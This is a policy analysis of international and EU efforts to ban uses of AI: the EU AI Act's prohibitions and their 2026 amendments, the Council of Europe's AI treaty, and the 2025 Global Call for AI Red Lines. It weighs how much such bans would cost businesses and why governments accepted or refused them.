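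Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk", which brings duties such as testing and documentation. In a 2025 consultation, several respondents asked the EU to ban it in sensitive settings such as migration. The European Commission explained in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that it declined because it had no evidence that the high-risk rules gave too little protection. Those rules had not yet taken effect, and now won't until December 2027.

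The hardest bargaining was over police use of live face recognition in public places. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban the practice completely, but the member governments insisted on exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes such as murder and armed robbery. The country must first pass a law that allows this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, and the whole AI Act exempts military and national security uses. The governments that agreed to these bans kept the widest exceptions for themselves, which is a bad sign for a treaty meant to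 restrain states.

### How much business the bans cost

Critics of Article 5 say that it mostly forbids things few companies sell, and the record largely supports them. HireVue, an American maker of job-interview software, said in early 2021 that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion detection from its face-analysis service. The best-known target of the ban on scraping is Clearview AI, an American firm with a database of billions of faces. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had already fined it a combined €90 million or so under older law.

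Companies also had a chance to object to the bans in the Commission's 2025 consultation, which drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 93 from associations. Most respondents did not ask the Commission to remove any bans, and slightly more than 10% wanted additional ones. The Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the result is better evidence of indifference than of support. But companies that were losing a lot of money because of the bans would probably have complained.

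Banned conduct can be common even if few established companies profit from it. The Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents that an OECD database had collected worldwide, mostly from news reports, between January 2024 and May 2025. About a fifth, including financial scams and sexual deepfakes, either fell under Article 5 or were similar enough for the Commission to consider whether the article should cover them.

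### Fines without cases

Violations of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the AI Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers who break the rules on foundation models face a maximum fine of less than half that.

Authorities have had little time to use these powers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates enforcement from August 2025, when the rules on penalties took effect. The Commission dates it from August 2026, when the rules on supervision and investigations took effect. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also gives August 2026 as the start of the Commission's own power to enforce the bans. By early December no authority appeared to have announced a fine under Article 5, which may be because companies obey the bans or because few officials are checking.

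The Commission has concentrated on frontier developers so far. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices. These questions concern the act's duties for foundation models, which include no outright bans.

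### The campaign to stop the clock

The AI Act's broadest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that helps choose job applicants, grade students, assess borrowers or run critical infrastructure, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts and medical devices. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Unlike the bans, these duties affect many lawful products.

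In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, signed an open letter, "Stop the Clock", requesting a two-year pause on the duties for high-risk systems and foundation models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. They did not ask the EU to suspend the bans, which had already applied for five months.

The Commission replied that there would be no pause. Four months later, on November 19, it proposed one for high-risk systems. Their duties would begin only after the Commission had confirmed that technical standards and other guidance were ready, and in any case by fixed final dates. Parliament and the member governments replaced this arrangement with firm dates in a deal on May 7, 2026:

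- Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software: from August 2026 to December 2, 2027
- AI built into regulated products: from August 2027 to August 2, 2028

The companies got less than they wanted. The delays were 16 and 12 months instead of two years, and the duties for foundation models took effect on time. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the governments also rejected a Commission plan to let developers skip registration if they judge their own system exempt from the high-risk rules. But machinery makers won a lasting concession. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply to them directly, and machinery law will cover those risks instead.

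The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the changes as part of an effort to "boost Europe's competitiveness". The law gives a more practical reason. The standards companies needed and the national authorities meant to supervise those companies were both late, which would have made compliance more expensive. Cooley reports that both industry and member states had raised such concerns. Even a government indifferent to the companies' profits might have hesitated to enforce rules before anyone could say how to meet them. The campaign probably made the delay longer and easier to propose, but it had a good argument.

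### A new ban in the same law

The Commission's November proposal contained no new bans, and governments had shown little interest in any. When the Commission consulted them in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change Article 5, and nine confirmed this in writing.

Users of Grok, the AI assistant on Elon Musk's social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The Commission later concluded that the AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover such images, because the systems do not manipulate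 the victims into doing anything.

Negotiators added a ban that some called the "Grok amendment". It closes a gap in Article 5 that the Commission's official review also identified, but the review is dated May 20, nearly two weeks after the deal on the ban. The Grok scandal mattered more than the annual review that was supposed to keep the list up to date.

The European Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the governments adopted it on June 29. Parliament voted on the delay and the ban together, so the result doesn't show how much support each had. Some members may have accepted the delay to get the ban.

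The ban's drafters tried to protect makers of ordinary image generators. According to the law's preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to create or alter images. Companies may not sell a system meant to produce sexual images of people without their consent. They also may not sell one that foreseeably produces such images without major modification, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These might include filters, training the model to refuse, and monitoring for abuse. Users break the ban only if they make such images on purpose. Cartoons, medical simulations and virtual fitting rooms stay legal, within limits.

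The ban therefore closes the business of apps whose purpose is to digitally undress people, which is probably worth tens of millions of dollars a year and has few respectable defenders. For general image generators, it works more like a ban on behavior. Their developers have to pay for good safeguards, though many large developers already had some.

### Enforcing the new ban

The ban took effect on December 2 with no exemption for systems already on sale. The same day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It again used the Digital Services Act, because app stores and search engines are the main routes to these apps.

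Austria, Belgium and Croatia still lacked the legal basis to enforce the ban. Austria had missed an August 2025 deadline to name an authority. In a letter the week before, 81 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate without waiting for complaints and to threaten such countries with legal action. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who helped initiate the letter, called a ban without enforcement a scarecrow, according to the Greens' press release *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026).

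Even diligent authorities will have trouble enforcing the ban against the worst offenders. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. In most cases they did not find a live image. For example, some members' names appeared on pages that advertised nudify tools, or in search results for content that may have been removed. Most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU, where a fine based on worldwide turnover is a weak deterrent. Shultz and colleagues want to pressure the companies these sites depend on, such as payment providers and web hosts.

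### Why the ban passed and the duties stalled

The EU added a narrow ban on certain uses of AI and postponed broad duties in the same law. This fits the idea that governments resist rules more when those rules burden more lawful business. But this is only one law, and the ban and the duties differ in more than cost.

Missing standards are the most obvious alternative explanation. A developer of hiring software needs to know how much testing is enough, whereas the maker of an undressing app only needs to stop selling it. But makers of general image generators also need to know which safeguards are "adequate", and the Commission had only draft guidelines on this when the ban took effect. It is accepting comments on the draft until January 8, 2027. So lawmakers accepted some uncertainty with the ban that they would not accept with the high-risk duties. Lower costs and the outrage over Grok both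 help explain the difference.

Without the scandal, the ban on nudify apps probably would not have passed in 2026. Its low cost may have been necessary, but it was not enough, since the ban would have cost just as little in May 2025, when governments saw no need to add anything to the list. The same may be true of bans on dangerous AI. A ban on self-copying could cost little and still not pass until an incident builds support for it.

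The EU also has advantages that no AI treaty would have. Its voting rules can bind reluctant governments, and the Commission can sue a government in the EU's courts for failing to apply EU law. Few treaties have courts that can order members to comply. The EU's market of roughly 450 million people also gives foreign companies a reason to obey the bans. Even with these advantages, Austria missed a deadline by more than a year, and a reluctant great power could do far worse under a treaty.

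The list also has little to do with the dangers behind calls for an international ban, and does not mention biological weapons or AI that escapes human control. The closest proposal was one member state's suggestion to ban AI systems intended to create or spread malware. The Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover that risk and promised to keep monitoring it.

The second part of the nudify ban is a more useful model for such dangers, because it holds developers responsible for what their systems foreseeably do, even if unintended. Developers can afford to comply because the safeguards only have to be reasonable. The few abusive images that get past a filter that stops nearly all of them can do terrible harm to the people in them, but the developer can then improve the filter. For a model that could help someone make a pandemic pathogen, even one failure might be unacceptable. Governments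 would want much stronger proof of safety, which could turn the ban into a capability limit.

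## The Council of Europe's AI treaty and its treatment of companies

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on September 5, 2024. It came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Governments that join promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty doesn't ban any use of AI or limit how capable a system may be. It also lets each government choose how to deal with private companies, which looks like a concession to commerce.

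### The talks

A preparatory committee worked from 2019 to 2021, and the committee that negotiated the treaty first met in April 2022. Eleven countries that are not members of the Council of Europe joined as observers, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, according to its explanatory report (2024). Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also joined as observers. China, India and Russia did not take part.

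Hoxtell (2025) gives the fullest account of the bargaining in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, drawing on interviews with seven people, most of them participants. The United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote. The Commission didn't want a treaty that conflicted with the AI Act, which the EU was still writing. It slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation didn't begin until spring 2023.

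Governments then moved the drafting into a group that excluded companies and campaigners, saying this would save time and stop leaks. A Council of Europe draft from December 2023 still contained rival versions of a preamble clause on privacy, but negotiators finished the text in March 2024.

### The company clause

The negotiators considered two ways of handling companies. An "opt-out" model would apply the treaty to companies unless a government exempted them, while an "opt-in" model would cover only public authorities unless a government chose to extend it to companies. The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public authorities and for companies working on their behalf. Canada, Japan and Britain supported this position. The Commission wanted the opt-out model, and civil society groups argued that most of the risks to human rights came from companies.

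The Commission's position was weaker than it looked, because many EU governments, including France and Germany, cared more about getting countries to join the treaty than about strict rules. A loose treaty would make little difference at home, where the AI Act would bind companies anyway.

The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) requires every member to "address risks and impacts" from private companies' AI. Each government must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures." Hoxtell calls this a victory for the opt-in model, though the requirement is slightly stronger than that because no government may ignore companies. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the other measures can be voluntary and need not include new laws. A government could therefore probably comply by persuading companies to follow a code of conduct.

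Governments can also change their declarations at any time. The drafters expected countries that leave companies out to change their approach as their own regulation develops, but a country that includes companies could later leave them out.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed declarations from only three signatories as of late October 2026. The EU will apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any. Norway is the only signatory outside the EU that has so far committed to applying the principles to companies, although Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced when the treaty opened for signature that the AI Act "goes global," Eunews reported.

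### What else the treaty leaves out

The company clause is one of several that narrow the treaty:

| Subject | Key words | What governments avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, Article 3(1)(b) | "other appropriate measures" | Having to apply the treaty's principles to companies |
| National security, Article 3(2) | "shall not be required to apply this Convention" | Treaty duties for AI that protects their security interests |
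| Research, Article 3(3) | "not yet made available for use" | Treaty duties for most development before release |
| Defense, Article 3(4) | "do not fall within the scope" | Any rule on military AI |
| Bans, Article 16(4) | "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" | Having to impose one |

The two main negotiators, the United States and the EU, swapped roles on national security. According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, partly so that countries like China could not join without accepting limits on them. The EU refused because EU law leaves national security to the member governments, which insisted on exempting it from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. American companies' interests therefore can't explain the treaty's national security exemption.

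The Council of Europe says the drafters took the wording of the treaty's defense exemption from the organization's statute, which is older than AI and puts national defense outside its work.

The research exemption has the clearest economic motive. Civil society groups wanted duties to begin at the design stage, and officials resisted because they feared stifling innovation. The treaty covers tests that could themselves interfere with human rights, and the design of a system that goes on sale should in principle comply too. But a developer could train a model of any power outside the treaty if it avoided such tests and didn't release the model. This leaves a large gap for dangers that might arise inside a laboratory, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

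### How the bans shrank

Earlier plans were firmer about prohibitions. The preparatory committee's 2021 outline envisaged full or partial bans on AI that posed an unacceptable risk, and singled out some biometric surveillance and social scoring for attention. A working draft of July 2023 would have required governments to set up mechanisms for imposing moratoria or bans. Civil society groups wanted the treaty itself to name forbidden uses.

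The final Article 16(4) requires governments only to consider whether they need a ban, so a government that considers one and decides against it has complied. The requirement covers only uses that governments themselves judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe adds that they should consider bans only where the risk is unacceptable, and may first look for ways to reduce it.

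Because the drafting was confidential, outsiders can't say exactly why the stronger wording disappeared. The most likely reason is that most governments preferred a text that many countries could sign, which is how Hoxtell explains the treaty's looseness in general. A duty to create mechanisms for bans might also have required new legal powers, which American negotiators could not promise.

Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for why the treaty has no list of banned uses. In December 2023, while the treaty talks were still going on, EU governments accepted such a list in the AI Act, and few established companies had much to lose from it. A similar list in the treaty would have cost business little. But it would have required dozens of countries to agree on which uses to ban, including some that their own police might want.

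Even a firm version of Article 16(4) would have covered only part of what people mean by dangerous AI. The clause concerns "certain uses," so it could support a ban on using AI to design weapons, for example. It would not easily support a ban on a behavior, such as an AI system copying itself without permission, because the system isn't being used for anything when it does that. It could not support a limit on capabilities at all.

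### Why Washington wanted companies left out

Hoxtell attributes the American position mainly to the limits of presidential power. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so the negotiators could make promises about the government's own AI but not about a bank's or a retailer's. This account relies heavily on an anonymous interview with a government participant, and officials may prefer to cite legal limits rather than business interests. It is still credible, because the American offer closely matched what the president could already do. The offer covered government contractors, whom the executive branch could regulate, but no other companies.

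Presidential power can't explain everything, because the opt-out model would also have let the United States exempt its companies. The main difference is that it would have had to do so openly, in a human rights treaty. Hoxtell notes that the final compromise spared it this embarrassment, and avoiding embarrassment is a political motive rather than a constitutional one.

The president could also have asked the Senate to approve a stronger treaty and Congress to pass a law implementing it. The United States did both for the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors enter private plants. If Biden's officials assumed that Congress would refuse, the obstacle was partly political, and Congress gives industry's interests a great deal of weight. Economic motives may therefore have shaped the American position indirectly, even if no negotiator was trying to protect a company.

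American law explains the allies' support even less well. British governments can usually get laws through Parliament, and Canada's government was trying to pass a law on private companies' AI at the time. Britain may have wanted light regulation to help growth, as Hoxtell suggests it generally does. Canada may mainly have wanted to keep the United States in the treaty.

The United States also had security reasons to want an agreement. Biden's officials hoped that a treaty among democracies would set standards for governments' use of AI and help in the contest with China. Rivalry with China, usually cited as an argument against limits on AI, thus gave them a reason to accept some.

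The EU, too, may have had commercial motives as well as a concern for rights. Its companies already faced the AI Act, so they would have benefited from a treaty that imposed similar duties on foreign competitors in their home markets. This would have been a sensible argument for the Commission to make, though Hoxtell doesn't report that it did.

### Companies with little to fight

Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce took part in the talks but said little. According to Hoxtell, they saw early on that the treaty would consist of broad principles for governments to interpret. American companies expected no new rules from it, and European companies would have to obey the AI Act anyway. Their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft appeared.

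They mostly wanted the treaty to match the AI Act and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to avoid duties that would fall unevenly on different kinds of company. They also asked for the OECD's definition of AI, which the final treaty uses.

The companies' silence could mean that business interests played no part, or that governments had already accommodated them. The second explanation is more plausible for the company clause. In a 2021 consultation, some respondents, particularly from industry, had warned that rigid rules might stifle innovation, and others had suggested that self-regulation could replace binding rules, so officials knew what companies wanted without a lobbying campaign. But the silence suggests that very little money was at stake. The treaty creates no new human rights, has no inspectors and imposes no fines. Members must set up their own oversight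 bodies, report to one another within two years of joining and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

Companies can now associate themselves with the treaty's goals without giving up much. In October 2026, Microsoft signed a cooperation agreement with the Council of Europe to promote human rights in the age of AI (Council of Europe, 2026).

### Many signatures and one ratification

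The treaty had 21 signatories by September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). One is the EU, which signed for its 27 members. Fifteen are European countries outside the EU, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Six of the eleven outside countries that joined the talks have not signed, among them Australia, Mexico and Argentina.

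A country that signs the treaty must also ratify it to become a member. Only the EU has ratified it, on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe countries, and takes effect more than three months after the fifth. The EU was still the only party in late October 2026, so the treaty can't take effect before February 2027.

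That isn't unusually slow. The organization's 2001 treaty on cybercrime had the same requirement and took more than two and a half years to enter into force. It later spread well beyond Europe and influenced laws in many countries, so supporters of the AI treaty like the comparison.

### Was the flexibility worth it?

Critics think governments conceded too much. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors," according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Defenders reply that a stricter text would have attracted fewer countries, and that members can strengthen it later.

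So far the critics have the stronger case. The company clause was kept loose mainly to bring in the United States. The United States signed, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. Britain, Canada and Japan, which also wanted the looser clause, have not ratified either. The EU gave up default coverage of companies to obtain these signatures, and it is still the only party to the treaty. Defenders can fairly say that these countries might not have signed a stricter treaty, and that a later American government could ratify this one without starting again.

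The critics are less convincing when they blame business interests for the weakness of the whole treaty. Those interests probably influenced the company clause and the research exemption, but the security and defense exemptions had other causes, and the desire to attract many members weakened nearly every provision.

Later agreements could add what this one lacks. The preamble says that "further instruments" may supplement the treaty, and ozone policy offers an encouraging precedent. Governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna in 1985 that required no cuts in CFCs, then agreed on cuts in Montreal two years later. The 1992 climate framework also led to a protocol, in Kyoto, but the United States refused to join it. A framework makes limits easier to negotiate once the leading countries want them, but it doesn't create that willingness.

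Every party to the AI treaty must accept an amendment before it takes effect, so one government could block a change to the company clause. A separate protocol could avoid this problem by binding only the countries that joined it. Under Article 31, a country that took no part in the talks can join the treaty only if it is invited and the parties consent unanimously, though Hoxtell describes the treaty as open to any state. China therefore could not join without the EU's approval. The Council of Europe's statute also excludes national defense, so a protocol negotiated there would probably leave out military AI, which is what rival powers would most want each other to limit.

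## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines: whose business would it have touched?

On September 22, 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, a group of scientists, politicians and campaigners asked governments for the prohibitions that the Council of Europe's treaty had left out. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms." A red line is a use or behavior of AI that governments forbid outright, whatever its benefits. The text warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of human control, but it contains no list of prohibitions.

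Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organizations signed at the start. By July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organizations had signed, according to the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the agency that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

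Some signatories worked for companies that a treaty would bind. They included Jakub Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and senior researchers at Google. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organization, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta did not.

### Examples instead of a list

The campaign's website listed eight examples of possible red lines at the launch and now lists ten. The organizers endorse none of them in particular and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats. This made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it gave governments no text to accept or refuse. Any estimate of the cost to business has to rely on the examples, and the cost depends heavily on how negotiators would have worded them.

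*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, shows how the wording of a ban on mass surveillance can change what it prohibits. Under a use ban, a system is allowed to be capable of watching the public as long as nobody deploys it for that purpose. Under a behavior ban, an AI agent must never monitor public streets for security, even if its user asks. The use ban would mostly affect companies that sell to the police, while the behavior ban could also affect doorbell camera makers.

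The table applies the same test to all ten examples. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Possible red line | Who earns money from it | Wording that would spare lawful business | AI developers' own rules | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear weapons | Nobody, though contractors sell warning and communication systems | Forbid only launch and other critical decisions | Seldom relevant | Almost none |
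| Lethal autonomous weapons | Makers of drones and missiles | Allow weapons under meaningful human control | Divided | High for defense companies |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Makers of cameras and face recognition | Allow targeted searches and ordinary credit scores | Divided on surveillance | High for surveillance companies, low for others |
| Posing as a human | Companion apps, voice products, scammers | Require disclosure | Generally forbid deception | Low, or moderate if role-play counts |
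| Harm to children | Companion apps, toys, tutoring software | Allow products that pass an assessment | Forbid sexual material | Moderate for products aimed at children |
| Superhuman mass persuasion | Advertisers, political consultants | Allow ordinary advertising | Generally forbid influence campaigns | Low, unless "manipulate" is broad |
| Malicious cyber use | Security testers, spyware makers | Allow access for vetted users | Forbid attacks | Low for closed models, high for open ones |
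| Help with weapons of mass destruction | No lawful seller | Allow authorized research | Forbid it | Low |
| Self-copying or self-improvement without permission | Frontier developers, indirectly | Require human approval | Some promise to halt under certain conditions | Low to very high |
| AI that nobody can switch off | Nobody | Allow a backup to take over essential services | Some promise shutdown mechanisms | Low for closed models, high for open ones |

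### Defense and surveillance

Autonomous weapons have the clearest market. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. That covers many drones and vessels that would stay legal, because the campaign's example forbids only weapons that kill without "meaningful human control." A drone maker's losses would depend on whether that phrase required a person to approve every strike or only to choose the area where the drone searches for targets.

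General AI developers can give up this business more easily. According to the campaign's website, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits. But company policies can change. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

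Surveillance is another established industry. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, had revenue of about $13 billion in 2024, though much of its equipment is used to guard shops and warehouses and would remain legal under a narrow ban. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. The recommendation isn't binding, and governments that watch their citizens closely can deny that their surveillance is *mass* surveillance.

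Governments are the main buyers of weapons and surveillance systems, so a state that refuses these red lines may be protecting its own powers rather than its suppliers' profits. In its first months, the campaign held six workshops with diplomats, researchers and company staff. The same six risks came up each time, and mass surveillance was not among them.

### Companions, voices and advertising

A ban on AI posing as a human would cost companies little if they could comply by disclosing that a product is AI, which EU law already requires in most cases. A bank's AI phone agent can say at the start of a call that it is a machine, though some customers will hang up. The voice company ElevenLabs, which passed $200 million in annualized revenue in 2025, also sells dubbing and audiobook narration, where the listener isn't talking to anyone.

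The article on the OECD's site describes a stricter behavior ban, under which an AI system must never claim to be a person or suggest that it has a physical presence. That would be a problem for companion apps, whose customers often pay for a character who acts like a human partner. It would also affect characters in video games. Drafters could make an exception for users who know they are talking to a machine and want the fiction, but this would be harder to defend for children.

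The campaign's two newer examples concern children and mass persuasion. The one on children would ban sexual images of children, which no lawful business sells. It would also require companies that make AI for children to assess their products' effects on children's rights before release and monitor them afterward, which would cost a toy company money but not close it down.

The persuasion example could affect advertising, a far larger industry, from which Meta alone earned about $160 billion in 2024. The wording covers only systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations, but advertisers would still have good reason to care how "manipulate" is defined.

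### Hacking, weapons and the off switch

Companies spend heavily on finding weaknesses in their own networks before criminals do, and an AI system that can break into a power station's computers can also help the people who defend those computers. The cyber example would therefore forbid only the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could still sell such an agent to security companies it had vetted.

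That solution doesn't work for developers who publish their models for anyone to download, because they can't control who uses them or add a reliable filter later. For them, the example would be a capability limit, since they would have to stop publishing once their models became good enough at hacking. Z.ai, which signed the Call, publishes many of its models for download, as do several other Chinese companies and Mistral. The ban on AI that nobody can switch off raises the same difficulty, because these developers can't shut down downloaded copies the way OpenAI can shut down a model on its own servers.

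No legitimate business depends on helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and the large developers already forbid it, so the cost of a ban would come from the safeguards. The campaign's example covers any system that "facilitates" weapons development, which, read strictly, could include a good AI biology tutor. The more careful version on the OECD site forbids detailed, actionable help to an "unauthorised user", so an authorised vaccine laboratory could still get it.

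### Automated AI research

The most valuable activity on the list is using AI to build better AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and other frontier developers also want AI to do much of this work. If they succeed, every product they sell could improve faster. Revenue figures don't measure the value of this activity because developers don't sell it directly.

The campaign's example would forbid systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization." This could ban systems that are able to do these things without authorization, or only the act of doing them without it. Under the second reading, OpenAI could comply by having its staff approve each project. This would slow its work somewhat, and how much would depend on whether one approval could cover a year of experiments or each change to a model needed its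 own. A ban on unauthorized self-copying would slow it even less.

A ban on AI that is *capable* of copying or improving itself would be enormously costly. An agent that can write software, rent servers and run training experiments probably has most of the skills it needs to do either, whether or not anyone allows it to. Programmers pay for those same skills, so a treaty with this wording would forbid the best coding products on the market or soon to reach it.

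OpenAI has accepted something like a red line here, at least on paper. The campaign quotes the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, which require it to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 version applied the same rule to a model that could fully automate AI research. But OpenAI decides when a model has reached these levels and which safeguards are adequate, and it can rewrite the rule, whereas a treaty would give those decisions to someone else.

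Pachocki's signature suggests that he either saw no conflict between the Call and OpenAI's research goal or was willing to accept one. It doesn't show how he interpreted the Call, since the organizers note that their examples may not reflect every signatory's views.

### Washington's answer

Two days after the Call's launch, the UN Security Council debated AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He was rejecting UN governance of AI in general, so this was at most an indirect answer to the Call.

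CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as the only country to push back that week. It attributes the refusal to beliefs that international governance would slow innovation and hinder the spread of American technology and values, and that China has growing influence over the bodies involved. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation."

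American officials kept to this position for the next year. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered at the UN in October, called global control of AI "counterproductive", citing national sovereignty and "unnecessary restrictions that could hinder progress." Kratsios repeated the rejection at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where the campaign had hoped governments would endorse a first set of red lines. According to Common Dreams, he said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control."

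A small opening came in June 2026, when a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms," Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported. In September, though, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in," according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

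China supported a global framework under the UN in 2025, which CSIS interprets partly as an attempt to dilute American influence. Russia's position was closer to Washington's. At another Security Council meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate argued that each country should decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

### What companies said

Microsoft and Meta spoke at the launch of the UN's AI dialogue in the week of the Call. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about helping poorer countries get access to AI. Meta encouraged other governments to follow the American AI Action Plan, which criticizes most international efforts to govern AI. CSIS doesn't report either company discussing red lines.

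A year later, at the September 2026 Security Council meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That ban was one of the campaign's examples, and it would cost Anthropic very little. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks.

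### The deadline

The campaign hoped that by the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations on red lines or willing governments would launch them with a joint statement. By early December, neither had happened, and governments had turned to testing and reporting instead.

In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to submit to mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds." They did not ask for a ban. The United States and China did not sign.

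On November 9, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, joined a declaration at a meeting hosted by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. They promised outside testing and shutdown mechanisms but set no shared limits on risk, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). CeSIA, which helps run the red lines campaign, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits several earlier initiatives, including the September leaders' statement, but not the Global Call.

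Autonomous weapons are the only example on which governments were holding formal treaty talks, and those stalled in November. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes Russia and the United States as wanting fewer restrictions on developing such weapons. Two days after the talks ended, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). If countries took the full year, they would miss the Call's deadline by almost 11 months.

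### Why refuse cheap bans?

Most of the examples could have been worded so that they cost lawful businesses little, which counts against the view that AI is too valuable to ban. The campaign had no fixed list, so a government that wanted to protect its industry could have accepted the items on nuclear weapons and weapons of mass destruction and declined the rest. The United States instead rejected the whole idea of international control.

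Nuclear command is the best evidence that something other than commerce was preventing agreement. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No company would lose a sale if the two countries wrote that into a treaty, but they haven't. Sovereignty, distrust and the wish to keep military options open explain this better than concern for economic growth does.

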